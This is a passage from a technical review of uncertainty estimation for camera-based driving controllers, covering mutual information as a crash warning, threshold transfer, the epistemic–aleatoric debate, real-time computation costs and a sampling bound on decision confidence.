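where the network computes the weights π_k, the centres μ_k and, usually, the widths σ_k from the image. *Variational End-to-End Navigation and Localization* (2018), also by Amini and colleagues, used such an output on a full-scale car. One Gaussian was enough for following a lane, and several appeared at forks, turns and intersections. *CeDR-Nav* (2026) uses a mixture for robot navigation because similar observations in its training data can call for different actions. The controller has to choose one of the peaks, since the mean of the mixture would again point at the obstacle.

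A network can also predict the side as a separate decision. In *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026), the network proposes a side for each obstacle, and a conventional controller then computes the motion under safety constraints for that side. Training included mirrored scenes with the sides swapped, which doubled the data to 126,066 steps. With a yes-or-no label, the network predicts a probability near one half for a perfectly symmetrical scene, but the controller still goes to one side.

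For continuous outputs with several peaks, the variance between weight samples misses an important kind of disagreement. One sample might predict 10 degrees left or right with equal probability, while another predicts a single broad Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Their means and variances are the same, but they disagree about whether driving straight on is sensible. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, use mutual information to detect this. The entropy of a Gaussian mixture has no exact formula, so they subtract an upper bound on the samples' average entropy from a lower bound on the total. The result never exceeds the true mutual information, so a high value proves that the samples disagree. However, the value can also be low when they disagree, so a warning based on it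 could fail to trigger.

Guilhoto and colleagues tested the bound as a way of choosing new training data. It matched or beat every alternative they tried on three benchmarks. They did not test it on driving or as an alarm.

### Whether uncertainty rises before a crash

Michelmore and colleagues compared the measures in 2018 in the Udacity simulator, a simple program in which a car laps a track. They had 24,496 images from the car's front camera, of which 8,037 came from Udacity and the rest from their own driving at about 15 miles per hour. They reserved a random fifth for testing. They compared their regression version of PilotNet with the 200-bin classification version, using 128 dropout passes per image.

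The regression network crashed about twice per lap, while the classification network crashed between zero and one time per lap. The classification network chose the right bin for 67% of images, and many of its misses were only a few bins away.

Their first test was whether uncertainty is higher when the steering is wrong. They drew the predicted angle on 200 random test images as a straight line covering about three seconds of travel, and labelled an image unsafe if the line ended off the road. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random unsafe image has a higher uncertainty than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.64 for predictive variance in the regression network and 0.77 for mutual information in the classification network. A mutual information threshold of 0.612 caught 81% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 28% of the safe ones.

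The difference between 0.64 and 0.77 is weaker evidence for mutual information than it appears. The study does not give the number of unsafe images. If 20 of the 200 were unsafe, the usual approximation gives standard errors of about 0.07 and 0.06, and the scores would be only 1.4 standard errors apart. With 50 unsafe images, they would be about two standard errors apart. The scores also come from different networks that made different mistakes, so the difference reflects the controllers as well as the measures. The three classification measures share a network, which makes them easier to compare, and mutual information did best among them too.

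The second test let the car drive until it crashed, then compared the uncertainty from one to six seconds before the crash with values recorded before moments of normal driving. Mutual information was most informative three seconds before the event. A threshold of 0.501 flagged 73% of the cases that ended in a crash and 28% of those that did not.

They chose the three-second interval and the threshold on the same data that produced these rates, so the rates would probably be worse on new drives. Even 28% is a high false positive rate for a warning. If one moment in a hundred came three seconds before a crash, only one alarm in 39 would be correct.

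The study gives details for five crashes but not the total number of crashes. In those five, mutual information first passed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact. Ordinary images also pass the threshold 28% of the time. If successive images were independent, the chance of ten ordinary ones in a row staying below it would be about 4%. The real chance is higher because neighbouring images resemble each other, but a crossing at some point in the seven seconds before a crash is still unremarkable. The timing of the highest peak is more informative, and it varied from 1.2 to 5.2 seconds before the crash.

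The results might also have a simpler explanation, that mutual information detected bends. Tight bends are rare in training, so they tend to raise uncertainty, and they are also where a lane-following car is likely to leave the road. In a bend, even a straight line drawn at the correct steering angle can leave the road. Comparing mutual information with an alarm based only on how sharply the car was steering would have tested this explanation. Michelmore and colleagues described their results as preliminary, which is fair, because the study gives a reason to investigate mutual information further but does not establish how well it predicts crashes.

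### Why a threshold does not carry over to another network

The 2018 study set its entropy threshold at 3.51. With 200 bins, entropy can reach log 200, or 5.30 nats. The 2019 controllers divided a steering range from −1 to 1 into tenths, which gives about 20 bins and a maximum entropy of 3.00 nats. If the 2018 threshold was in nats (the study does not state the base of its logarithm), a controller with 20 bins could never reach it, even if it assigned every bin the same probability.

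Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* that mutual information also has an upper limit, which is the logarithm of the number of bins or of the number of samples, whichever is smaller. The limit is 4.85 nats for 200 bins and 128 samples, and 0.69 nats for two bins.

Rescaling by the maximum doesn't solve the problem. If an engineer splits each bin into ten and every sample spreads its probability evenly over the parts, entropy rises by log 10, or 2.30 nats, and mutual information stays the same. If the samples put more probability on different parts of the old bin, mutual information rises too. When half of the samples put all their probability on one quarter-degree bin and the other half put theirs on the next, mutual information is 0.69, which exceeds the 2018 threshold of 0.612 even though the samples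 differ by only a quarter of a degree. It would also be 0.69 if half of the samples put all their probability on hard left and the other half on hard right. Entropy and the variation ratio don't depend on the distance between bins either. Decision confidence does if its tolerance is in degrees and wider than a bin, so its threshold is the easiest to carry over to a different set of bins.

A small number of weight samples also underestimates mutual information on average. In case A, two samples come from the same half with probability one half, and the estimate is then 0. Otherwise it is 0.49. The average is 0.25, half of the true value. A threshold set with 128 passes is therefore too high for a controller that makes ten passes.

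Network size affects uncertainty measures by an amount that nobody can calculate in advance. Christensen and colleagues trained image classifiers with between 4 million and 41 million weights. As the networks grew, mutual information and the average entropy of the samples both fell, and mutual information shrank to about a fifth of their total. The larger networks were better at recognising unfamiliar images, so the lower values did not mean the measure had stopped working. But an engineer who replaced a small network with a large one and kept the same threshold would get fewer warnings. In 2019 Michelmore and colleagues set a new threshold of 0.45 for mutual information, based on the behaviour of the new controllers.

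### The dispute over mutual information

Most papers use mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy of the samples to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still presents this split as standard for choosing training data and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Critics dispute that the two quantities measure these kinds of uncertainty.

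Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. Suppose a controller's weight samples spread the probability of left evenly between 0 and 1, representing complete ignorance about an image. The mutual information is 0.19 nats, and the average entropy is 0.50. If half the samples instead give left a probability of 1 and the other half give right a probability of 1, mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69. Yet this second case represents less ignorance, because it rules out every probability except 0 and 1. Mutual information also changes when the spread does not, though the effect can be small. It is 0.030 nats for probabilities spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85, and 0.027 for those between 0.3 and 0.7.

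Wimmer and colleagues also question adding the two parts. Before training, a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum, and so should the total. If the two maximums are equal, aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, even on an ambiguous road. They conclude that the average entropy is only the network's current estimate of the true ambiguity, and that this estimate depends on how much the network has learned.

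The critics accept that the formulas are correct as information theory, and their objection only partly undermines the measure's use as a driving alarm. If two groups of weight samples predict opposite commands with high confidence, that is a good reason to brake. The measure's low value under ignorance is more dangerous, because a threshold tuned on sharp conflicts could miss an image for which the samples' predictions are vague and evenly spread.

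*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes a replacement that computes variances separately for each bin. The epistemic part for a bin is the variance of its probability across weight samples, which is 0.45², or about 0.20, in case A and zero in case B. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this measure on the grounds that it avoids the faults of mutual information. The measure does avoid the change with location, since two equally wide ranges have the same variance. But it keeps the fault concerning ignorance, because with two bins the variance is 0.08 when the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 0.25 when half the samples give a bin probability 0 and half give it probability 1.

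Another objection is empirical. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, computed both parts for 12 methods on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The rank correlation between the parts was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings, which suggests that they don't measure different things. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training set, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for at most 0.45.

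Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, including Mucsányi, softened this conclusion in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026). They generated artificial targets for 13 real datasets so that they could calculate the correct epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The correct values of the two had an average rank correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.50 for estimates from Monte Carlo dropout and 0.36 for those from ensembles. By this standard, both methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty reasonably well. However, the study covers regression on tables of numbers and uses variances, so it does not show that mutual information separates them well on camera images.

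The definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove is also disputed. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition and mutual information can contradict each other. A driving version of his example is a controller trained only on highway recordings, which contain no information about how to steer on a dirt track. Millions more highway images leave the mutual information on the dirt track at log 2, but a single informative drive there reduces it to zero. Guilhoto and colleagues prove that mutual information vanishes as data accumulate, but they assume that the data eventually determine the right parameters, which the highway data in this example never do.

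Mutual information is useful for a warning because it stays high on a road that the recordings do not cover. More troublingly, Young also proves that the disagreement in an ensemble can fall to zero while the true mutual information stays positive, and that in another training regime the disagreement depends only on the scale of the random starting weights. An exact calculation would give the warning in both situations, but a car has only the ensemble's estimate.

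Defenders of mutual information rely mainly on its track record. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses it for its conceptual foundation and practical success, despite acknowledging drawbacks. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* partly explains this success. In simple models where the exact answer is known, mutual information was a poor estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, but a better estimate of how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters. That makes it useful for deciding which images to label next, but success at this task does not necessarily carry over to warning a driver.

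The critics have shown that mutual information should not be read as the amount of uncertainty that more training would remove. They have not shown that it fails as an alarm, which depends on whether it is higher before errors than at other times. Predictive entropy is also worth computing in a driving controller, because mutual information is close to zero at an obstacle that drivers in the training data pass on both sides. Neither measure can detect an error that all the weight samples make confidently. Wizgall and colleagues show this for networks too simple to fit the data, where the samples agree closely but are all wrong.

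## Computing the measures within one control cycle

Reducing the T outputs for an image to one number takes little computation. With 128 samples and 200 bins, mutual information needs about 25,000 logarithms, whereas a single pass through PilotNet needs about 27 million multiplications. Nearly all the time goes into producing the outputs. A controller can save time by using less computation per sample or by replacing sampling with a formula that needs only one pass.

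### How much time the car has

A controller computes a measure in real time if it meets a deadline on every image. The frame rate sets one limit on processing time. At 30 frames per second, a controller that needs more than 33 milliseconds per image must skip images or fall further behind with each one.

A car keeps moving during the latency, the delay between an image and its result. In one test, 128 dropout passes took 46.9 milliseconds. In that time, a car travels 0.63 metres at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and about 1.5 metres at 70 mph.

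Whether that distance matters depends on how long the car or its driver needs to react. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, treat three seconds as enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph in the Udacity simulator. The car covers about 40 metres in that time, and a delay of 46.9 milliseconds takes up less than 2% of the three seconds. For a car drifting slowly out of its lane, the frame rate is the tighter limit. There is less room when a pedestrian steps into the road, since braking from 30 mph at 7 metres per second squared takes about 13 metres and every 100 milliseconds of computation adds another 1.3.

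Steering and the warning can have separate deadlines. A controller could steer with a single pass on every image and update its uncertainty on every second image, which would leave 67 milliseconds for sampling. The 2018 controller could not do this because it needed all 128 samples to choose its steering bin by vote.

Even the slowest image must meet the deadline, but most published timings are averages. *FALCON* (2026), a study of networks that map the occupied space around a car, measures the time from submitting a job to its completion, because that is the time that must fit within the deadline. For one such network, this time had a correlation of only 0.01 with the number of objects in view, so an engineer cannot use that number to predict which images will be slow. The study compares graphics processors (GPUs) with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure for one task.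 There appears to be no comparable published study of worst-case latency for Bayesian driving controllers.

### Making each sample cheaper

The simplest way to save time is to process all the samples for an image together. In 2018 Michelmore and colleagues copied each image 128 times into one batch and passed the batch through the network, with a different dropout mask for each copy. A desktop computer with an Intel Core i5-6600 processor kept up with the simulator, which sent six images per second on average, so each image took at most 167 milliseconds on average. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (2025) proposes the same technique for keeping a vehicle's sensors aligned with one another.

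Batching saves time because the processor loads each weight from memory once for all the copies and can use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. It doesn't reduce the number of multiplications, so once every unit is busy, the time grows in proportion to the number of copies.

Batching suits dropout especially well. A mask acts on the outputs of units, so all copies can share one weight matrix. In mean-field inference every copy has its own weights, which removes most of the benefit. In fully connected layers, the controller can avoid this by drawing the total input to each unit instead of the weights. Because the weights are independent Gaussians with means μ_i and variances σ_i², the total input is also Gaussian, with mean Σ μ_i a_i and variance Σ σ_i² a_i², where a_i are the incoming activations. All copies then share two matrices, one of means and one of variances.

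Computing the fixed layers once can save far more. If only the later layers vary between samples, the time per image is

t = t_fixed + T × t_sampled

Based on NVIDIA's published layer sizes, one pass through PilotNet takes 27 million multiplications, nearly all in the convolutional layers and about 120,000 in the fully connected layers. Running the whole network 128 times takes about 3.4 billion multiplications, whereas running the convolutional layers once and the fully connected layers 128 times takes about 42 million. The 2019 controllers could avoid almost all of the repeated computation this way because their convolutional layers are fixed, but the 2018 network could avoid little of it because it uses dropout in those layers.

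Samples can also come from earlier images. *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation* (Postels, Ferroni et al., 2019) describes an earlier method for video that treats images close together in time as the same scene. The network makes one pass per image with a new mask, and the last 20 outputs serve as 20 samples. This assumption is doubtful on a moving car. At 30 mph and 30 frames per second, 20 images span about 9 metres of road. When the car enters a bend, the correct steering changes over that distance, so the outputs spread out even if every weight sample agrees about every image. An obstacle that appears suddenly affects only one of the 20 outputs at first, which delays the warning when the car has the least time to react.

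Sampling takes more computation when the network has a memory of earlier images. Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, point out that such a network has to process the whole sequence again for every weight sample. A controller could avoid reprocessing the sequence by keeping 20 memories, each with its own fixed mask, and updating all of them on every new image. It would still need 20 passes per image, plus space to store the memories.

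### Measured times on small networks

| Study | Network and processor | Samples per image | Time per image | Distance at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michelmore and colleagues, 2018 | PilotNet variant, Core i5-6600 desktop | 128 dropout passes | at most 167 ms | at most 2.2 m |
| Loquercio and colleagues | DroNet, a small network for steering drones | 20 dropout passes | about 100 ms | 1.3 m |
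| Grewal and colleagues | DAVE-2 (PilotNet), Ryzen 7 3800XT | 32 dropout passes | 13.6 ms | 0.18 m |
| Grewal and colleagues | same | 128 dropout passes | 46.9 ms | 0.63 m |
| Grewal and colleagues | same | 5 ensemble members | 2.5 ms | 0.03 m |
| Grewal and colleagues | same | 50 ensemble members | 17.7 ms | 0.24 m |

The times are not directly comparable across studies because each pass in Loquercio and colleagues' method also carries an estimate of camera noise through the network, which adds computation. Loquercio and colleagues found 20 samples enough for a good estimate of the steering variance and considered ten estimates per second acceptable for controlling a vehicle.

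Grewal and colleagues ran the passes as parallel threads on all 16 virtual cores of the computer's main processor, with no other hardware. They conclude that small ensembles are the most efficient option. Small ensembles are faster because five members were enough for useful warnings, whereas the best dropout setting used 32 passes. The time per sample, calculated by dividing the total time by the number of samples, is similar for both methods, at about 0.4 milliseconds for a dropout pass and between 0.35 and 0.5 for an ensemble member. Going from 32 dropout passes to 128 more than tripled the computation time without improving the warnings. Their network had dropout between all its layers, so it could not reuse the early layers' results between passes. A version with dropout only near the output would be faster.

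Memory is not a serious obstacle at this size. The best dropout setting used 635 MB and the ensemble of 50 used 1.37 GB. Each saved network takes up about 4.7 MB, so the weights of all 50 total about 235 MB, and most of the ensemble's remaining memory is presumably software and intermediate results. SelfOracle, a monitor that checks how well a separate network reconstructs the camera image, used 27.6 GB in the same tests and took 12.8 milliseconds per image.

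### Current driving models on vehicle hardware

These results may not hold for current driving models, which can be thousands of times larger than PilotNet. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) reports times for driving models running on the Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer for vehicles and robots, mounted in a car. SimWAM took 1,710 milliseconds per plan, and DriveWAM took 5,105. The paper's speedup method cut these times to 870 and 3,733 milliseconds. Even then, a car at 30 mph covers about 12 metres while SimWAM computes one plan, and 50 metres while DriveWAM does. Each plan covers a stretch of future driving, so the car can follow the previous one in the meantime, but there is no time to repeat the computation. Twenty complete passes of the sped-up SimWAM, one after another, would take more than 17 seconds.

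Both models turn random noise into a plan in a series of steps, so repeating those steps with new noise gives a different plan. The weights stay the same each time, so the spread of these plans reflects the variation within one network, not disagreement between weight samples. Repeating the steps is also slow, since they take 452 of the 870 milliseconds in the faster SimWAM.

The bottleneck on vehicle hardware can be memory rather than arithmetic, which changes the case for batching. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) tested a driving model for a lunar rover that took a median of 225 milliseconds on a desktop GPU, the RTX 5090. For the Jetson AGX Thor, an embedded computer, the paper estimates the minimum time with the formula

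T = Σ max( operations / operations per second, bytes moved / memory bandwidth )

where the sum runs over the blocks of the network. Each block takes at least as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its data transfer. The Thor's arithmetic is slightly faster than the desktop card's by the paper's figures, but it moves 273 GB per second against 1,792. The estimate is 108 milliseconds for the desktop card, where arithmetic is the limit, and 340 for the Thor, where memory is.

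Based on these figures, the arithmetic for one pass would take at most about 90 milliseconds on the Thor. If most of the data moved during a pass are weights, the Thor could process three copies of an image with different dropout masks in one pass with little extra time. Twenty copies would take much longer, since their arithmetic alone would take well over a second.

Sampling only the output layers is more practical. In the rover's model these layers took 2 milliseconds, compared with 183 for the large vision-language network that feeds them, so running them 20 times would take about 40 milliseconds. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does something similar with UniAD, a large end-to-end driving network, by placing dropout in one module of the planner, computing everything outside the planner once, and running the planner four more times.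 Four samples give a coarse estimate, since a proportion computed from them can take only five values.

The UniAD test used the released weights without retraining. If training did not include the same dropout, Gal and Ghahramani's link between dropout and Bayes' rule does not apply, and the dropout rate is a free choice. Loquercio and colleagues also switch dropout on only after training, but they try 20 rates and keep the one that best fits the known steering angles. This ties the size of the uncertainty to the errors on the images used to choose the rate, at least on average.

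### Carrying variance through the layers

A single-pass method replaces the samples with a formula for their spread. Postels and colleagues treat dropout as a measurement error in the activations and carry the error forward to the output:

1. At a dropout layer, a unit with activation a gets the variance p(1 − p)a², where p is the dropout rate.
2. At a linear layer with weight matrix W, the covariance matrix Σ of the activations becomes WΣWᵀ.
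3. At a non-linear layer, Σ becomes JΣJᵀ, where J holds the slopes of the non-linear functions at the current activations.

The second step is exact, but the third approximates a curve with a straight line. The covariance matrix has one entry for every pair of units, so PilotNet's first convolutional layer, with about 73,000 outputs, would need over five billion entries. For image networks, Postels and colleagues therefore keep only the variances on the diagonal and treat the units as independent. The computation then takes about as much work as an ordinary forward pass.

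Treating units as independent can cause large errors. Suppose one unit with variance 1 feeds two units that copy its value, and the output adds the copies. The output is twice the original value, so its variance is 4, but the diagonal rule gives 1 + 1 = 2. If the output instead subtracts one copy from the other, its true variance is 0, but the rule still gives 2.

Postels and colleagues measured this error on Bayesian SegNet, a network that labels each pixel of a street scene. When the network had dropout in its middle layers, the propagated variances were far too small. On average, they differed from the variances of 50 dropout samples by 93.7% of the mean sampled variance. The two methods still marked similar regions as uncertain, and errors increased with both variances. A car could therefore use the propagated variance for a warning, but the warning would almost never trigger if its threshold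 were set from sampled variances. The two variances were close in a network that estimates distance and has dropout only before its final layer.

Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, extend this approach to networks with Gaussian weights. Let a weight have mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, and let the activation it multiplies have mean m_i and variance v_i. If all of these are independent, the variance of the unit's total input is

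Σ_i [ m_i² σ_i² + v_i (μ_i² + σ_i²) ] + Var[b]

The first term comes from uncertainty in the weight, the second comes from uncertainty in the activation, and b is the constant added to the sum. The method uses slopes at the non-linear layers, as Postels and colleagues do. In a transformer, the architecture of most large models, an attention layer sets how much each part of the input contributes to the others. Li and colleagues treat these proportions as certain and carry variance only through the values being combined. A scaling factor fitted on held-out data then corrects the variance.

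On NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, an image transformer took 3.7 milliseconds for an ordinary pass and 4.4 with this method, compared with 191 to 208 for sampling. Keeping the covariances between the values in the attention layers raised the time to 14.7 milliseconds. The overhead was small partly because Li and colleagues gave distributions only to weights in the transformer's last two blocks. For a small network with a few fully connected layers, the time rose from 0.07 to 0.54 milliseconds. A network like PilotNet is therefore likely to have a larger relative overhead, though it should still be well under the time available for each image.

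The straight-line approximation fails badly for some ReLU units. If a unit's input has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the slope at the mean is zero, so the approximation gives an output of exactly 0 with no variance, and the calculation loses all of the unit's uncertainty. The input is actually positive 46% of the time, and the output has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.55.

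*Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact mean and variance for such units, assuming a Gaussian input. It also changes the rule for normalisation layers, which divide activations by their standard deviation across the layer. The older rule computes that standard deviation from the mean activations alone, while the new one also includes the activations' average variance. A scaling factor fitted at each important layer keeps errors from building up. The method takes two to three times as long as an ordinary pass and uses roughly twice the memory.

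Wieczorek and colleagues compared the methods by the share of images a network could classify with an error rate below 1% if it declined those it was least confident about. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, a network using only the mean weights could classify 52.8%. The method of Li and colleagues reached 51.3%, four weight samples 56.0%, and the new method 56.9%. Wieczorek and colleagues attribute the poor result of Li and colleagues' method to its final scaling factor, which changes all variances together and leaves the order of the images the same. A warning with a threshold also depends on this order.

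They tested classifiers on images and on questions about images, and left detecting unfamiliar inputs to future work. A driving controller needs uncertainty measures mainly for unfamiliar images, so the advantage over four samples may not hold for driving.

### Uncertainty in the last layer only

If only the last layer has uncertain weights, the formula is much simpler. The network computes its features φ once, and the last layer combines them linearly. With weight means w̄ and covariance S, the output has mean w̄ᵀφ and variance φᵀSφ. These expressions are exact for Gaussian weights, so the only approximations are in S and in treating the weights in all other layers as fixed.

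Suppose there are two features, the first active in almost every training image and the second in very few. The data then determine the first weight well and the second poorly, so the weights' covariance matrix S might have 0.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The variance φᵀSφ is 0.09 for an image with φ = (3, 0) and 9 for one with φ = (0, 3). The variance is large when an image activates features that were rare in training, but an unfamiliar object that leaves the features unchanged cannot raise it.

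A last-layer Laplace approximation computes the covariance S after ordinary training. It measures how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights and inverts that curvature to get S. Where the curvature is sharp, small changes to the weights raise the loss substantially, so the variance is small. The method is attractive for a controller that already drives well because it needs no retraining.

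The Laplace method can also cover every layer if one replaces the network with a linear function of its weights near their trained values. The output variance is then JᵀΣJ, where J holds the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) argue in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* that the usual approximation of the curvature already amounts to this replacement, so predictions should use the linear version too. They found that this largely corrected the poor fit that results from using Laplace weight samples in the original network. A PilotNet with 20 steering bins would need about five million derivatives per image. In the transformer tests of Li and colleagues, the linear version took 17.2 milliseconds when it covered the last two blocks and 5.5 milliseconds when it covered only the last layer.

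In the same tests, sampling took 189 milliseconds even when only the last layer was uncertain. Fifty ordinary passes at 3.7 milliseconds each would take about as long, which suggests that the software reran the whole network for every sample. Computing the features once and reusing them would have removed nearly all of that time. The comparison therefore overstates the advantage of single-pass methods when only the last layer is uncertain.

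Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, learn S during training instead. For regression with noise variance s², their objective for each training image is

log N(y; w̄ᵀφ, s²) − φᵀSφ / (2s²)

minus a share of the KL divergence from the prior. The first part rewards accurate steering. The second penalises uncertainty on images that the network has seen, while the KL term keeps S from shrinking to zero. Training needs no sampling. The network can learn its features together with the last layer, or an engineer can keep the features of a finished network and train only the new layer.

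For regression, the predicted variance is φᵀSφ + s², where the first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. This is an advantage over the dropout variance of the 2018 controller, whose constant came from the engineer's settings. But s² is the same for every image, so it doesn't reflect differences in ambiguity caused by glare. The extra computation grows with the square of the number of features. PilotNet's last hidden layer has only ten units, so the covariance matrix has 100 entries. Even with 64 features, *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) describes the extra computation as negligible compared with the rest of the network.

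Critics object that a linear last layer is too simple. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) notes that the output is always Gaussian, without skew or heavy tails, and argues that the method cannot forecast uncertainty properly where data are sparse. Li and colleagues also report lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 with uncertainty in the last layer (85%) than in two attention layers (88%), along with worse predicted probabilities. However, they retrained only the last layer in the first case and the attention layers in the second, so some of the difference probably comes from the training.

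### From a Gaussian output to the measures

Propagation and last-layer methods both return a Gaussian, for the steering angle in regression or for the scores of the bins in classification. In regression the variance is available immediately, and decision confidence has a formula. If the controller steers at the mean and the weight samples have standard deviation s, then

η = 2Φ(ε/s) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With a tolerance ε of 2 degrees, η is 0.95 when s is 1 degree and 0.38 when s is 4 degrees. The standard deviation in this formula has to exclude the aleatoric part, because decision confidence concerns only disagreement between weight samples.

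The formula is wrong when the weight samples form two groups. If half of them give a steering angle of 10 degrees left and half 10 degrees right, the formula gives a decision confidence of 0.16 instead of the true value of 0. That is still low enough to trigger most warnings, but the Gaussian does not show that there are two good options, so the controller cannot choose between them.

In classification, the Gaussian has to pass through softmax, and the average result has no exact formula. One can instead draw sets of scores from the Gaussian and apply softmax to each. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty, draws 100 sets of scores for a variational last layer and treats them like the outputs of an ensemble, so all the classification measures can be computed from them. The network does not have to run again for each draw, so for about 20 bins the draws add very little time.

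The Laplace bridge avoids even these draws. Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020), in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, convert the Gaussian over scores into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. For K bins whose scores have means μ_k and variances Σ_kk, the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution are

α_k = (1/Σ_kk) · (1 − 2/K + (e^{μ_k}/K²) Σ_l e^{−μ_l})

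If two bins have mean scores of zero and variances of 1, both Dirichlet parameters are 0.5, and most of the probability is on networks that strongly favour one bin. If the variances are 0.1 instead, both parameters are 5, and most networks give the two bins nearly equal probability. The predictive entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases, but the mutual information, which has an exact formula for a Dirichlet distribution, is 0.31 nats in the first and 0.05 in the second.

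Hobbhahn and colleagues report that the bridge was about 400 times faster than drawing 1,000 samples. This figure covers only the step from scores to probabilities, which takes little time in a controller anyway, so the bridge's accuracy matters more than its speed. With 10 categories of photographs and a diagonal covariance, the average top probability on familiar images was 0.95 by sampling and 0.97 by the bridge. With 100 categories, it was 0.76 by sampling and 0.59 by the bridge. The approximation seems safe for a controller with about 20 bins but would need checking for one with 200.

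The formula also leaves out the covariances between scores. Neighbouring steering bins tend to gain or lose probability together, but in a Dirichlet distribution a rise in one bin's probability always comes with an average fall in the others. This can distort a measure that pools neighbouring bins, such as decision confidence with a wide tolerance. In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) included a Laplace bridge network that classified the road ahead in their tests for an autonomous racing car.

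### Evidential regression

*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), also by Amini and colleagues, does without a distribution over weights. An ordinary network with fixed weights outputs four numbers for each image instead of one steering angle. The first, γ, is the predicted angle. The other three, ν, α and β, describe how uncertain the network is about the mean and the variance of the correct steering. From them one computes

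aleatoric uncertainty = β / (α − 1)

epistemic uncertainty = β / (ν(α − 1))

Evidential regression needs only one forward pass and a few divisions, which is less computation than any other method. The network is trained to output four numbers that define a distribution under which the recorded steering is probable. An additional loss term penalises strong evidence when the prediction is wrong.

The recorded steering cannot determine how to divide the total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The distribution of the steering angle depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so different values of β and ν can give the same distribution. For example, with γ fixed and α = 2, setting ν = 1 and β = 1 makes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both 1. Setting ν = 0.1 and β ≈ 0.18 makes aleatoric uncertainty about 0.18 and epistemic uncertainty about 1.82. Both settings fit any recording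 equally well, so the division depends on the penalty term, whose strength the engineer chooses.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, conclude that the method is a heuristic and does not quantify uncertainty exactly. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies an evidential method to search-engine clicks, cites proofs that minimising an evidential loss does not represent epistemic uncertainty properly, but keeps the method as a useful proxy.

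The epistemic term therefore lacks the Bayesian meaning that the other methods at least approximate. It does not describe a posterior over weights, and more data need not reduce it in the way Bayes' rule requires. Decision confidence, as Michelmore and colleagues defined it, cannot be computed for such a network because there are no weight samples to count. The epistemic term could still be a good alarm if it rises before steering errors, but an engineer could establish that only by experiment.

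## What the sampling bound guarantees

A controller that runs an image through 20 weight samples gets an estimate of its decision confidence, and another 20 samples would give a slightly different estimate. The "statistical guarantees" in the title of the 2019 paper by Michelmore and colleagues limit this sampling error. They come from an inequality that an engineer can use, before the car drives, to calculate a sufficient number of samples for a chosen accuracy.

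### Deriving the number of samples

For each weight sample i, let X_i be 1 if the network's output lies within the tolerance of the chosen command, and 0 otherwise. Decision confidence η is the probability that X_i is 1, so the mean of X_i is η × 1 + (1 − η) × 0 = η. The controller's estimate η̂, the share of samples that agree with the command, is the average of X_i over n samples. Estimating η is therefore the same problem as estimating a biased coin's probability of heads from n tosses.

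The chance that η̂ is too high by θ or more has a limit, which follows in three steps:

1. Take any s > 0. A non-negative variable reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Applying this to exp(s Σ(X_i − η)) gives P(η̂ − η ≥ θ) ≤ exp(−snθ) · E[exp(s Σ(X_i − η))].
2. If the samples are independent, the mean on the right is a product of n separate means. Each is at most exp(s²/8), which holds for any variable between 0 and 1. The limit becomes exp(−snθ + ns²/8).
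3. The choice s = 4θ makes this as small as possible, namely exp(−2nθ²).

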